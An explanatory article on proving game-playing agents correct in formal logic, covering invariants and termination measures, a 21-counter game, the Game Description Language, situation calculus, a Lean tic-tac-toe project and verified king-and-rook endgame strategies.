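# Proving game-playing agents correct in formal logic, and the limits of such proofs for AI systems

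## What it means to prove an agent correct

A game-playing agent is a program or machine that chooses moves in a game. Proving such an agent correct means deriving in formal logic that its strategy secures a stated result, such as never losing, against every opponent who follows the rules. This is a form of formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish properties of programs and hardware. Most proofs about game-playing agents concern small games with exact rules, such as chess endings with three or four pieces, noughts and crosses, and games played with a pile of counters.

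A proof starts from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. Every later line must follow from earlier ones by a rule of inference. Each rule depends only on the form of the statements, so a computer can check whether it was applied correctly. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes formal proofs, which have enough detail for a computer to check, from informal proofs, which have enough rigour to convince an intelligent and skeptical person. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, is software that accepts a theorem only after checking every step of its proof.

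### Game axioms, decision rules and a claim

Proofs about agents begin with the rules of the game. A position is a complete state of the game, including whose turn it is. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (Janičić, Marić and Maliković, 2018) lists what a formal account of chess has to define: positions, the initial position, which positions and moves are legal, and which positions are won or drawn. Details such as how pieces capture only help to define these. We call the resulting axioms G.

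A second set of axioms, A, describes the agent. It consists of decision rules, each of which states the moves the agent may choose in a given kind of position. A set of decision rules that covers every position the agent can meet is a strategy. A strategy is a function if it always fixes one move, and a relation if it sometimes allows several. Charles Babbage, the English designer of mechanical computers, faced the second case when he planned a machine to play noughts and crosses. When two moves were equally good, the machine would have attempted both at once, so he had it count the games it had won so far and take the first move if the number was even and the second if it was odd (described in the chapter "The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge" of his 1864 memoir, republished by Standard Ebooks). A proof often doesn't need such a tie-breaking rule, because one theorem covers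 every way of choosing among the allowed moves if all of them are good enough.

The last ingredient is the claim C, a specification: a statement in formal logic of what the agent must achieve. The correctness theorem then has the form

**G and A together imply C.**

This is a conditional statement. Proving it does not show that G describes the actual game or that the running program follows A.

The phrase "for every legal reply" in C matters because the rules in A apply only to the agent, while the opponent may make any move that G permits. *TicTacToe*, an undated description of noughts and crosses in the specification language TLA+, shows what can go wrong without the phrase. Three of its rules define the game and four give tactics: complete a line if you can, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise take the centre, otherwise take a corner. Its theorem is that neither player ever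 wins. But both players must follow the tactics, so the theorem covers only games in which the tactics play against themselves. An opponent who ignores them can win. Suppose the first player opens in a corner, the second takes the centre, and the first takes the opposite corner. Following the tactics, the second player now takes one of the two free corners. The first player takes the last corner, which blocks the second player's diagonal and creates two threats. The second player can stop only one of them, and loses.

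### Never losing and eventually winning

In Lamport's terms, "the agent never loses" is a safety property, a claim that something will not happen, while "the agent eventually wins" is a liveness property, a claim that something must happen. An agent can satisfy the first forever without achieving the second. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, calls a program "value-preserving" if it always moves from a won position to another won position. Such a program might keep moving between won positions and never deliver checkmate. Max Bramer wrote a value-preserving program for king and pawn against king that sorted positions into 19 classes. Niblett reports that later research showed the program was not correct, and that Bramer produced a correct version with 20 classes.

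Safety is usually proved with an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If no position with the property is a loss, the agent never loses. Proving liveness requires a termination measure, a quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as a whole number that each step lowers and that never goes below zero. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in 1985 that any correctness property of individual runs of a program is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

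### Twenty-one counters

Two players share a pile of 21 counters. Each in turn takes one, two or three, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game axioms G are:

1. A position consists of the number n of counters in the pile and the player whose turn it is. Play begins with n = 21 and the agent to move.
2. While n is above 0, the player to move takes k counters, where k is 1, 2 or 3 and no larger than n. The pile falls to n − k and the turn passes.
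3. When n = 0 the game is over, and the player who took the last counter has won.

The agent's only decision rule, A, is to take a number of counters that leaves a multiple of four, zero included. The claim C is that the agent wins after finitely many moves, whatever legal replies the opponent makes.

The invariant is that n is a multiple of four on the opponent's turn and is not a multiple of four on the agent's turn. It holds at the start, since the agent moves first and 21 = 4 × 5 + 1. Two steps of the proof remain.

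*The agent moves.* By the invariant, n = 4q + r, where r is 1, 2 or 3. Taking r counters is legal and leaves 4q, a multiple of four, so the invariant holds on the opponent's turn. No other legal number leaves a multiple of four, so this strategy is a function. This step also shows that the agent always has a move that obeys A. A proof must show this, because if no legal move obeyed the rule, the agent would be stuck, and a claim about "every finished game in which the agent follows the rule" could be true merely because no such games existed.

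*The opponent moves.* Here n = 4q, and q is at least 1 because the game is not over. The opponent takes k and leaves 4(q − 1) + (4 − k). Since k is 1, 2 or 3, so is 4 − k, and the new pile is not a multiple of four, whichever legal move the opponent makes and however large the pile is.

Safety follows. The agent loses only if the opponent takes the last counter, and then it is the agent's turn with n = 0. Zero is a multiple of four, so the invariant excludes that position. For the win, let n itself be the termination measure. Every move lowers it by at least one, so the game lasts at most 21 moves, and as long as counters remain the player to move has a legal move. Play therefore stops only at n = 0, where the invariant makes it the opponent's turn. The agent took the last counter. (In fact the agent answers each k with 4 − k, the pile runs through 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0 after the agent's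 moves, and every game lasts exactly eleven moves.)

The arithmetic in the proof is easy, but finding an inductive invariant is hard. In Lamport's definition, such an invariant must remain true after a step from any state that satisfies it, even a state no run of the program can reach. The claim that the agent never faces an empty pile is true in every game, but it is not inductive. A pile of three on the opponent's turn satisfies it, and the opponent can then take all three. This position never arises in play, but the claim does not exclude it. Such proofs often have to establish something stronger than the claim of interest.

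### The same theorem, another game

If the third axiom is changed so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the players are playing a new game, with axioms G′. The theorem that G and A imply C is still true, and a proof assistant would still accept it, but it applies to the old game.

The proof that the agent takes the last counter never used the third axiom, so it also holds under G′, where it establishes that the agent loses every game. A better decision rule could not guarantee a win either. Under G′ a player can force a win by leaving one more than a multiple of four, and the agent starts by facing 21, which is already such a number. Whenever the agent takes k counters, the opponent can take 4 − k, leaving 17, 13, 9, 5 and finally 1, so that the agent has to take the last counter. The agent could use this method itself only if the opponent moved first.

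A mistake that makes the theorem false is less dangerous, because then the check fails. *TicTacToe* contains such a mistake. The line that combines the rules omits the blocking tactic, so a player may ignore a threat and lose. The theorem about draws is therefore false of the formula as printed, and anybody who tried to prove it would get stuck. But if G describes the wrong game and the theorem is still true, the proof can succeed, so somebody has to compare G with the actual rules.

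### Proof and sample games

Most people check a game-playing program by letting it play. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) describes the same habit among programmers in general, who try a program on particular cases, repair it when the results are wrong, and believe it will always work after a reasonable variety of successes. Hoare estimated that this often took more than half the time of a project.

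With 21 counters, the opponent has three choices on each of five turns, so there are 243 possible games, and testing all of them amounts to a proof by cases. With 401 counters there are 3¹⁰⁰ games, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to test, but the proof above still works if the number in its first line is changed.

When testers can only sample games, the result depends on the opponents. Suppose the agent follows its rule except that it takes two counters instead of three when seven are left, and that it takes one counter whenever no move satisfies the rule. Against an opponent who picks legal moves at random, this agent loses only if the opponent takes one counter from eight, then one from five, then all of the last three, which happens in one game out of 27. The agent would win all of ten test games about two times in three, but an opponent who knew this sequence would beat it every time.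 An attempt to prove the agent correct fails immediately, at the step where the agent is supposed to leave a multiple of four.

In *Formally Verified Endgame Tables*, Leslie-Hurd imagines a fault in ordinary software that crashes a computer once in a million hours of use. A tester would need about a million hours to see it, but among 50,000 users someone would encounter it every day. Niblett raised the same objection to relying on tests in chess. David Wilkins's program PARADISE looked for winning plans in middlegame positions, and Wilkins reported that it found no solution in three of 92 test positions. Niblett considered such testing important and necessary, but success on the other 89 positions gave no assurance that the program would solve the next one.

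Still, tests have one advantage over proofs because they run the actual program under the actual rules. In the game where the player who takes the last counter loses, a single test game would have exposed the fault.

### Origins

Babbage concluded that a machine could play any game of skill before the logic needed to prove anything about such a machine existed. Almost everyone he asked thought these games required human reason. His argument that they did not was close to the invariant proof above. Whatever the adversary does, the board is in one of its possible positions, so a machine only needs to move correctly in each of them. He did not prove that a particular list of rules does this. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played the chess ending of king and rook against king. According to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*,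 it forced checkmate however its human opponent played.

The logic came from the study of programs. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, names three founding articles, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969. Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when it finishes, and he gave axioms and inference rules for deriving such statements. His rule for loops uses an invariant: if one pass through the loop preserves P, then P still holds when the loop stops. The counter game fits this pattern, with one exchange of moves as the pass. But the rule does not prove that the loop stops, a deficiency Hoare pointed out. His example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. If y = 0, it runs forever, and the theorem about its result remains true. Hoare also saw that the axioms have to fit the machine. Computers of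 the time handled sums too large to store in different ways, so a theorem that relied on one treatment of overflow might not hold on a computer that used another.

The first proof about a chess program slightly predates Hoare's article. Huberman (1968), in *A Program to Play Chess End Games*, described a program that repeatedly searches for a "better" position it can force, and argued informally that it reaches checkmate in three endings. The argument sorts positions into finitely many levels, which serve as a termination measure. From any winning position the program can force a higher level, and no reply by the opponent lowers it again, so play must end, and it can only end in mate. Huberman worked through one part of the rook ending as an example and considered the detail of a full formal proof "excessive and uninstructive". Zuidema (1974), in *Chess, How to Program the Exceptions?*, stated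 without proof that a program for king and rook against king won from every starting position, but mainly complained that every rule in such a program has exceptions. Bratko (1978), in *Proving Correctness of Strategies in the AL1 Assertional Language*, proved a strategy correct for the same ending, and Bramer (1979), in *Testing Correctness of Strategies in Game-Playing Programs*, distinguished strategies that are merely correct from those that are optimal. By 1982 Niblett had used a computer to work through the cases in an alternative proof of Bratko's result.

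## Writing the rules of a game as axioms

Three English sentences were enough to state the axioms of the counter game, but a computer can check a proof only if the axioms are in a formal language. Two formal languages for games show what G must contain. They are the Game Description Language (GDL) and a version of the situation calculus, an older logic for reasoning about actions.

### The Game Description Language

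Michael Genesereth and the Stanford Logic Group developed GDL for an annual competition in general game playing. The competing programs receive the rules of a game they have never seen and have to play it without human help. A GDL description is a list of rules of the form `h :- b1, b2.`, which means that h holds if b1 and b2 both hold. Capital letters stand for variables. A description of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in most of this literature) might include these lines:

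```
init(cell(1,1,blank)).
init(turn(x)).
legal(P, mark(R,C)) :- true(turn(P)), true(cell(R,C,blank)).
next(cell(R,C,P))   :- does(P, mark(R,C)).
next(cell(R,C,M))   :- true(cell(R,C,M)), distinct(M, blank).
next(turn(o))       :- true(turn(x)).
terminal            :- line(P).
goal(P, 100)        :- line(P).
```

The `init` lines describe the initial position, in which the cells are blank and x is to move. A player may mark a blank cell on their turn. The game ends when a player has a line, and that player scores the maximum of 100 points. The full description also needs rules for the other eight cells, for blank cells that nobody marks, for draws, and for what counts as a line.

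To find the legal moves in a position, a program adds one `true` fact for each feature of the position and derives every instance of `legal` that follows. Then it adds a `does` fact for each player's move and derives every instance of `next`. The new position consists of exactly the facts it derives this way, so the rules have to cover what stays the same as well as what changes. Without the second `next` rule for cells, every mark would disappear one move after a player made it. In GDL, all players move at once, so in a game with turns the waiting player makes an empty move, usually called `noop`.

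Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing* (Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher, 2012) gives an example from Quarto, a game in which two players place 16 different pieces on a board of 16 cells. The game ends in a draw if no cell is blank and nobody has completed a line. Suppose someone tries to express this with a rule that the game is over if cell (X, Y) is not blank. A rule applies as soon as any choice of values for its variables satisfies it, so the game would end when the first piece is placed. The organisers of the 2006 competition used a description of Othello with a similar mistake, which nobody noticed until the competition itself.

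Here, as in the counter game, a proof can succeed about the wrong G. Haufe and colleagues address this by proving properties that the intended game should have. For example, trying to prove that Quarto is not over while a cell is blank and no line is complete would expose the faulty rule. This method catches only mistakes that violate a property someone thought to write down.

### Infinite domains and games that need not end

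GDL is meant for finite games. *Situation Calculus-based Programs for Representing and Reasoning about Game Structures* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce, 2010) instead describes games in the situation calculus, where quantifiers can range over infinitely many objects. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the situation before anybody has acted, and do(a, s) is the situation after doing action a in situation s. If X marks the centre and O then marks the middle of the top row, the resulting situation is do(move(O,1,2), do(move(X,2,2), S₀)).

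For every changeable feature of the game, a successor state axiom gives the exact conditions under which it holds after an action. In noughts and crosses, cell (r, c) contains m after action a if and only if

- a is the move that puts m in (r, c), or
- (r, c) contained m before, and a is not a move to (r, c).

The axiom in De Giacomo and colleagues' paper leaves out the last condition, which their explanation treats as implicit. Read literally, it makes the centre both blank and marked after X moves there, so O can mark it again. The logic allows this because the axioms don't contradict each other, but they describe a different game from the intended one.

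A game structure adds axioms about which situations are legal and who controls the next action. The 2010 version covers games with turns. *Situation Calculus Game Structures and GDL* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce, 2016) lets all players act at once and shows how to translate GDL descriptions into this form without changing the game's behaviour, as long as no auxiliary concept in the description refers back to itself. In one example, two guards chase a third player across a grid of 25 squares. If the grid is infinite, the third player can run away forever, so the game need not end. Another example is a repair shop that may receive an endless supply of different items. It has no winner, but one can still ask whether the robot doing the repairs can ensure that every item gets repaired. The axioms therefore serve as a small world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions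 affect its surroundings.

Because game structures are so general, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one has a given property expressible in the logic that De Giacomo and colleagues use. An algorithm can decide this when there are finitely many objects, or when there are infinitely many but only a limited number of facts about them hold at any one time, as in a repair shop with room for k items.

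### Proving a property by induction

A general game player benefits from knowing, for example, that players take turns or that a certain feature describes a board. Earlier programs played random games to see whether such a property ever failed, and relied on it if it didn't. Schiffel and Thielscher (2009), in *Automated Theorem Proving for General Game Playing*, replaced this guess with a proof by induction, which they handed to an answer set solver. An answer set solver is a program that takes a list of rules and searches for answer sets, collections of facts that satisfy the rules and in which the rules justify every fact. To prove a property, one asks the solver for a counterexample:

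1. *Base case.* The solver receives the rules of the game, the initial position, and the requirement that the property fails there.
2. *Induction step.* The solver may choose any combination of facts as the current position, provided the property holds in it. Every player makes a legal move, and the property must fail in the next position.

If neither task has an answer set, the property is an invariant of the game. The solver doesn't have to list the reachable positions. But the method requires that only finitely many different facts can occur in the game. GDL doesn't guarantee this, because its rules can describe a counter that grows without limit.

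*A Temporal Proof System for General Game Playing* (Thielscher and Voigt, 2010) extended the method to properties that concern several successive positions. Its example is the property that if cell (1,1) contains an x, it will still contain an x in the next position. To prove this, the solver uses copies of the rules for times 0, 1 and 2. In the base case, cell (1,1) is blank, so the "if" part is false and the property holds. In the induction step, a counterexample would need an x in the cell at time 1 and no x at time 2. But the second `next` rule for cells derives the x at time 2 from the x at time 1, so the solver finds no answer set and the proof is complete.

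Haufe and colleagues tested 19 games from past competitions, using the solver Clingo and a desktop computer. They grouped the properties into four sets. The first concerns unique values, such as whether a cell can hold only one piece. The second asks whether everybody always has a legal move and whether players take turns. The third is about scores, for instance whether they always add up to 100, and the last is about facts that never change back once they have changed. The times for five of the games, in seconds, were:

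| Game | Unique values | Legal moves | Scores | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Connect Four | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Othello | 4.80 | 1.55 | over 100 | 3.62 |
| Quarto | 12.19 | 9.09 | over 100 | 28.44 |
| Checkers | over 100 | over 100 | 9.90 | over 100 |

Across the 19 games, 56 of the 76 runs took less than five seconds, and eight reached the 100-second limit. This is fast enough for a competition, where programs have little time to study the rules. Checkers was too hard because double and triple jumps count as single moves, which makes the number of possible moves very large. The time depends on the size of the rules after the solver has replaced every variable with every possible value, and hardly at all on the number of positions in the game.

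These times measure how long the prover took to finish, whether or not it proved anything. In checkers, it finished checking three properties of the scores in 9.90 seconds without proving any of them. In Quarto, it proved 288 of the 582 persistence properties that were true at the start.

### True properties that fail the induction step

Some of these failures occur because the property is false. Others occur because the solver may choose any combination of facts as the current position, including ones that never arise in play. Schiffel and Thielscher met this problem when trying to prove that each cell in noughts and crosses has only one content. The solver returned a counterexample in which it was both players' turn. Both marked the blank cell (1,1) at the same moment, so it then contained an x and an o. The rules allow this because each player may mark a blank cell on their turn.

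The remedy is to first prove that it is always exactly one player's turn, and then add this as an assumption. Proving it took the solver less than a hundredth of a second. The added assumption rules out the counterexample, and the original proof succeeds. Among the 12 games that Schiffel and Thielscher tested, the proofs for Connect Four and Knightthrough succeeded only with this assumption. In five other games, including Othello and checkers, the solver ran out of memory with or without it.

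The claim about cells is true but not inductive, like the claim in the counter game that the agent never faces an empty pile. Haufe and colleagues therefore prove simple properties first and use them as assumptions when proving harder ones. Even so, their prover could not prove the true claim that players in Quarto always have a legal move. The properties already proved did not rule out a position in which a player has to place a piece but nobody has selected one. In a finite game a strong enough assumption always exists, since every legal move preserves the property "play can reach this position". But finding a short formula for that property may be as hard as exploring the whole game. A failed proof therefore leaves the question open until someone checks whether play can reach the counterexample.

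### Why an invariant cannot express that a player can win

All the properties so far are what Haufe and colleagues call local, meaning that one can establish them without searching a large part of the game tree. Having a winning strategy is a global property. Thielscher and Voigt point out that no invariant expresses it, because it may be true at the start and false later. For example, with 21 counters, the player who moves first can force a win. But if this player takes two and the opponent takes three, both legal moves, 16 counters are left and the opponent can now force a win.

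The invariant used to prove that the agent wins the counter game depends on both G and A. It holds only in games where the agent follows its decision rule, and somebody had to find that rule first. The methods of Schiffel, Thielscher and their co-authors, by contrast, start from G alone, where every player may make any legal move.

To express that X can win whatever O does, De Giacomo and colleagues use a fixpoint. Let W₀ be the set of positions in which X has already won. Each further set Wᵢ₊₁ contains all of Wᵢ, and also

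- every position with X to move in which *some* legal move leads into Wᵢ, and
- every position with O to move in which *all* legal moves lead into Wᵢ.

If the next set adds nothing new, the process has found every position from which X can force a win. It also gives X a winning strategy, which is to keep moving into a set with a lower number, and that number serves as a termination measure. In a finite game the sets must eventually stop growing, but computing them can require searching most of the game tree.

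Kmiec and Lespérance tried this on several games in *Infinite States Verification in Game-Theoretic Logics*. For ordinary noughts and crosses, their program searched the whole game and confirmed that X cannot force a win from the empty board. X can force a win if X takes the centre and O replies with a cell that is not a corner.

They also worked through infinite games by hand, using formulas instead of lists of positions. In one, X and O take turns switching any one light on or off in an infinite row, and X wins if lights 1 and 2 are both on. W₁ adds the positions where one of the two is on and it is X's turn. W₂ adds nothing, because O can always switch that light off again. This proof takes a few lines of logic and covers infinitely many positions, including the start, where both lights are off and X therefore has no winning strategy.

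The process doesn't always stop. In another example, a single player wants to light lamp 1, but can light a lamp only if its right-hand neighbour is already on. Wᵢ consists of the positions in which at least one of the lamps 1 to i + 1 is on, so it keeps growing as i increases. Kmiec and Lespérance made the process stop by adding the facts that lamp 5 is on at the start and that a lamp that is on at the start stays on. The second fact is an invariant, which they proved by induction. Invariants can't state that a player is able to win, but they can make a proof of this possible.

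### Noughts and crosses in Lean

A recent project shows how much one can prove about a game without proving anything about a player. In August 2025 the software engineer Adolfo Ochagavía announced a version of noughts and crosses for two human players, with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. According to his article *Tic-tac-toe meets Lean 4*, it took 20 hours and 1,000 lines of code. Lean is also a programming language, so these theorems are about the program that people play, while the answer set proofs above are about a description of the rules. Ochagavía proved that:

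- the players alternate;
- each move puts the current player's mark in a cell;
- the numbers of X and O marks are always possible ones, so a board never has two X marks and no O;
- nobody has a line while the game is in progress;
- if there is a winner, only that player has a line;
- in a draw the board is full and nobody has a line.

The first two have theorems of their own. The other four follow from an invariant that Ochagavía calls well-formedness and proves by induction, as in the proofs for GDL.

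All six theorems are about G, so they would hold even if both players moved at random or one of them tried to lose. The project has no A yet. When a reader of the forum thread *Tic-tac-toe in Lean* (2025) asked for a proof that neither player can force a win, Ochagavía answered, "That's the next step". The to-do list in the project's documentation, *Formalized tic-tac-toe, using Lean 4*, includes two theorems about a computer opponent. The first is that a defensive player can lose only when the other side attacks two cells at once, which is how the player using the tactics in the TLA+ description of the game lost. The second is that a player who looks two steps ahead never loses. In June 2026 both theorems were still on the list, and the player that looks two steps ahead had not been written.

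Two players can fill the nine cells in at most 362,880 orders, so the game's size does not prevent a proof. Ochagavía notes that one could prove a player unbeatable by enumerating every possible board.

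## Decision rules proved to win: king and rook against king

White, with a king and a rook, can always force checkmate against a lone king if it is White's turn. The three pieces have 399,112 legal positions, and White is to move in 175,168 of them. Torres y Quevedo's machine played this ending, and Zuidema found it full of exceptions. Since 1978, researchers have proved in several ways that a short list of decision rules wins the ending against every defence.

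### From advice on paper to a computer-checked theorem

Bratko wrote the rules for the 1978 proof in AL1 (Advice Language 1). *Implementing Search Heuristics Using the AL1 Advice-Taking System* (Bratko, 1979) describes AL1 as a way to convey expert knowledge to a problem solver. A piece of advice in AL1 specifies the goals to reach, the conditions to preserve on the way, which first moves to consider, and how far ahead to look. The program searches for a plan that reaches the goals however the opponent replies.

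Bratko's table for the rook ending has five pieces of advice, which the program tries in order. It looks for a mate within two moves, then for a rook move that shrinks the area open to the black king, then for a king move that helps the rook, then for a waiting move that gives nothing away. If all of these fail, it looks for a way to get the rook between the two kings within three moves. The proof rests on five lemmas, which Niblett restates:

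- White can always get the rook safely between the kings.
- No reply by Black undoes this. (This lemma and the one about shrinking the area within three moves also allow for one special arrangement of the three pieces.)
- If the white king is far from the rook's corner of the area, it can come closer.
- Once it is close, White can shrink the area within three moves.
- When only two squares are left, White mates.

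Bratko proved the lemmas by hand. Niblett checked them by computer, working backwards. To prove the first lemma, for example, the computer marked every position with Black to move in which the rook stands between the kings. It then went back five half-moves (moves by one player) and confirmed that it had reached every position with White to move. Running Bratko's program on each position instead could have taken a month, at about 30 seconds per move.

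Niblett also gave a proof that needs no lemmas. It works backwards from the checkmates, marking won positions, like the fixpoint that shows whether a player can force a win. But it marks a position with White to move only once every move the advice might choose there leads to a won position. Play might repeat forever from any position left unmarked at the end, but there were none. The computation took less than 15 minutes and showed that White mates within 69 half-moves, whereas Bratko's argument gave a bound of 77.

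These proofs show that the strategy is correct in Bramer's sense, meaning that it wins, but not necessarily in the fewest possible moves, as an optimal strategy would. Bramer developed a correct strategy for the same ending by repeatedly refining rules after analysing trees of won games. Although optimality is the stronger property, it is easier to check. Given a table of the distance to mate from every position, one can test an optimal strategy one move at a time, because each move must bring mate closer. A correct strategy may sometimes move away from mate, and Niblett points out that correctness is therefore a global property. The table can't establish it one move at a time, so a proof needs some other quantity that keeps decreasing.

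Three decades later, Maliković, Čubrilo and Janičić, in *Formalization of a Strategy for the KRK Chess Endgame*, wrote the rules of the ending and Bratko's strategy in the proof assistant Coq, but did not yet prove that the strategy wins. They found that Bratko's own Prolog program for the strategy was wrong in some positions. Maliković and Janičić (2013), in *Proving correctness of a KRK chess endgame strategy by sat-based constraint solving*, then proved the lemmas for a similar strategy with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula made of true-or-false variables can be true. They called this the first computer-assisted high-level proof for a chess endgame strategy, although Niblett had checked Bratko's lemmas by computer in 1982. Marić, Janičić and Maliković (2015), in *Proving correctness of a KRK chess endgame strategy*, formalized the whole argument in Isabelle/HOL. The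 2019 journal article by Janičić and colleagues, the source of the strategy and figures below, compares the methods and extends the theorem to larger boards.

### The seven rules

The rules use two geometric notions, the *room* and the *critical square*. The rook's row and column divide the board into rectangles, and the black king cannot leave its rectangle without crossing a line the rook attacks. The room is the number of columns plus the number of rows in this rectangle. With the rook on d3 and the black king on b2, the king has three columns (a to c) and two rows (1 and 2), so the room is 5. If the rook and the black king share a row or column, the king is not confined and the room counts as 15, one more than the largest value a rectangle can give. The critical square is the square next to the rook in the direction of the black king, c2 in this example. The white king moves toward this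 square to support the rook.

Bratko measured the room by its area. Maliković and colleagues used the sum of its width and height instead, because they wanted to state everything in linear arithmetic, which has addition and comparison but no multiplication of variables. Algorithms can decide whether a statement in this theory is true. A rook move changes only the room's width or its height, so the area shrinks exactly when the sum does.

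The rook is *exposed* if the white king is too far away to protect it in time. With Black to move, this means that the white king needs more moves to reach the rook than the black king does. With White to move, it means at least two more. The rook *divides* the kings if its column lies strictly between theirs, or its row does. White plays the first rule in this table that applies:

| Rule | White's move | Positions where it applies |
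|---|---|---|
| 1. Mate now | gives checkmate | 1,512 |
| 2. Mate next | allows White to mate on the next turn, whatever Black replies | 4,676 |
| 3. Squeeze | moves the rook to make the room smaller, so that it divides the kings and is not exposed | 116,504 |
| 4. Approach | moves the king closer to the critical square, diagonally if possible, with the rook still dividing the kings and not exposed | 16,180 |
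| 5. Keep room | moves the king no farther from the rook, diagonally if possible, under the same conditions | 3,344 |
| 6. Rook home | moves the rook to a row or column next to the white king's | 32,520 |
| 7. Rook safe | moves the rook to a different edge, away from the black king or next to both kings | 432 |

The table omits some details. Rules 3 to 7 forbid stalemate, a draw in which Black has no legal move but is not in check. Rule 4 also allows one arrangement in which the rook does not divide the kings. The kings face each other two squares apart, and the rook stands beside the white king, at a right angle to the line between the kings. Rules 4 and 5 have extra conditions when the room is 3 or less, mainly to keep the white king off the edge. Under rule 6 the rook may stand next to the black king only if the white king guards it. In prose, Janičić and colleagues describe rule 6 as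 putting the rook next to the white king, but their formal definition, which the theorem is about, requires only a neighbouring row or column.

The order of rules 1 and 2 matters. Niblett describes how a program that looks for any mate within two moves, and makes a new plan each turn, could fail to mate. Suppose the white king is on b6 and the black king on b8. White plays the rook to c6, intending to mate on c8 after the forced reply, king to a8. On the next turn, the program instead plans rook to d6, king to b8, rook to d8 mate. It plays the rook to d6, the black king returns to b8, and the program can go back to its first plan. If it keeps alternating, White never mates, even though each plan is sound. Bratko's advice avoids this by considering checks first.

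### One game

Put the white king on e4, the rook on a8 and the black king on d2, with White to move. The following game obeys the rules:

| Move | White | Rule | Room | Black's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rook to a3 | rook home | 9 | king to c2 |
| 2 | rook to d3 | squeeze | 5 | king to b1 |
| 3 | rook to c3 | squeeze | 4 | king to b2 |
| 4 | king to d3 | approach | 4 | king to a1 |
| 5 | rook to b3 | squeeze | 3 | king to a2 |
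| 6 | king to c2 | mate next | 3 | king to a1 |
| 7 | rook to a3 | mate now | | |

At the start no mate is near, and the only line between the kings is row 3. The rook can reach that row only on a3, which is three moves from the black king and four from the white king, so it would be exposed there and a squeeze is not allowed. No king move puts the rook between the kings, so rules 4 and 5 don't apply. Rule 6 allows the move to a3 because it applies even when the rook would be exposed.

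On move 4 the black king attacks the rook on c3. No rook move makes the room smaller, but the white king can step diagonally to d3, where it guards the rook and is closer to the critical square. After move 5, Black's only legal move is to a2. White's king then guards b1 and b2, so Black has to return to the corner, and the rook mates on the a column. Black could have held out longer by choosing other squares.

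### A relation first, then a function

On move 2 the rook can squeeze by going to d3, e3, f3 or g3, which leaves a room of 5, 6, 7 or 8. Only a program has to choose one of these moves, so Janičić and colleagues first define the strategy for the proof as a relation between positions. It holds between p and p′ if a rule allows White to move from p to p′ and no earlier rule applies in p. They then define a function that returns a single move. For a squeeze, this is the move that leaves the smallest room. For any other rule, it is the first of White's moves, in a fixed order, that satisfies the rule.

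To transfer a theorem from the relation to the function, one has to prove that the function always returns a move the relation allows. Every game played with the function is then a game the relation allows, so if all games the relation allows end in mate, every game played with the function does too.

Proving the lemmas for the relation, and then showing that the function obeys it, saves much computing time. The function's definition includes the statement that no other squeeze leaves a smaller room, and the solver would have to process this statement in every lemma although no lemma needs it. In the first version of the SAT proof, proving the lemmas directly for the function took 8,285 seconds. Proving them for the relation took 744 seconds, and showing that the function obeys the relation took another 638.

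### Six lemmas and a termination measure

Janičić and colleagues derive the theorem from six lemmas. They call squeeze, approach and keep room the *basic* moves.

1. After any move the strategy allows, Black cannot capture the rook.
2. After a "mate now" move, Black is in checkmate.
3. After a "mate next" move, White's following move is checkmate.
4. White plays rook home and rook safe only within the first three moves.
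5. If the room is greater than 3 and White plays three basic moves, then after Black's third reply the room is smaller, or it is the same and the white king is closer to the critical square.
6. If the room is 3 or less and White plays three basic moves, White's next move is "mate next" or "mate now".

The first lemma is the safety part of the argument: White never loses the rook. The fifth supplies a termination measure. Let r be the room and d the distance from the white king to the critical square, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. On an ordinary board d is at most 14. Define

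M = 15r + d.

If the room shrinks by at least one, 15r falls by at least 15 and d can rise by at most 14, so M falls. If the room stays the same, d falls, and so does M. The factor of 15 matters because a squeeze often increases d, as the critical square moves with the rook and the white king is left behind. In the game above, M falls from 15 × 5 + 4 = 79 before move 3 to 15 × 3 + 4 = 49 three moves later. The lemma considers three moves at a time because a keep-room move may lower neither r nor d.

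M is a non-negative whole number, so it cannot keep falling. After at most three opening moves, White plays only basic and mating moves. Therefore, eventually either White plays a mating move or the room drops to 3 or less. If the room drops to 3 or less, a mating move follows soon, by lemma 6. Lemmas 2 and 3 then complete the proof.

As in the counter game, the agent must never get stuck, so the argument also requires that some rule always applies. None of the six lemmas states this. The table of rules shows that it holds on the ordinary board, because its numbers add up to 175,168, the number of positions with White to move.

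### Three ways of checking the strategy

The quickest check uses no lemmas. Janičić and colleagues wrote a C program that, like Niblett's, works backwards from mate and marks won positions. White always plays the single move that the strategy function returns. The relevant code is about a hundred lines long, took half a day to write and runs in about five seconds. The first runs exposed bugs in their implementation of the rules. After they fixed these, the program marked all 175,168 positions and showed that White mates within 33 moves, or 65 half-moves.

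This backward analysis gives an exact bound, which the lemmas do not. With r as high as 15 at the start, the argument from M alone would allow several hundred moves. But the analysis does not explain why the strategy works, and its result depends on the C program being correct.

For the SAT proof, the constraint solver URSA turns the rules and the negation of a lemma into one formula. If no assignment of true and false satisfies it, the lemma has no counterexample. For the final version of the relation, the six formulas together have 421,191 variables and 1,479,162 clauses, and the solver takes 316 seconds. Most of the improvement over the first version came from two changes. Janičić and colleagues replaced readable but bulky definitions, such as that of checkmate, with short lists of patterns, after proving that the two agree. They also used the board's symmetry to consider only positions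 with the black king in one triangular eighth of the board.

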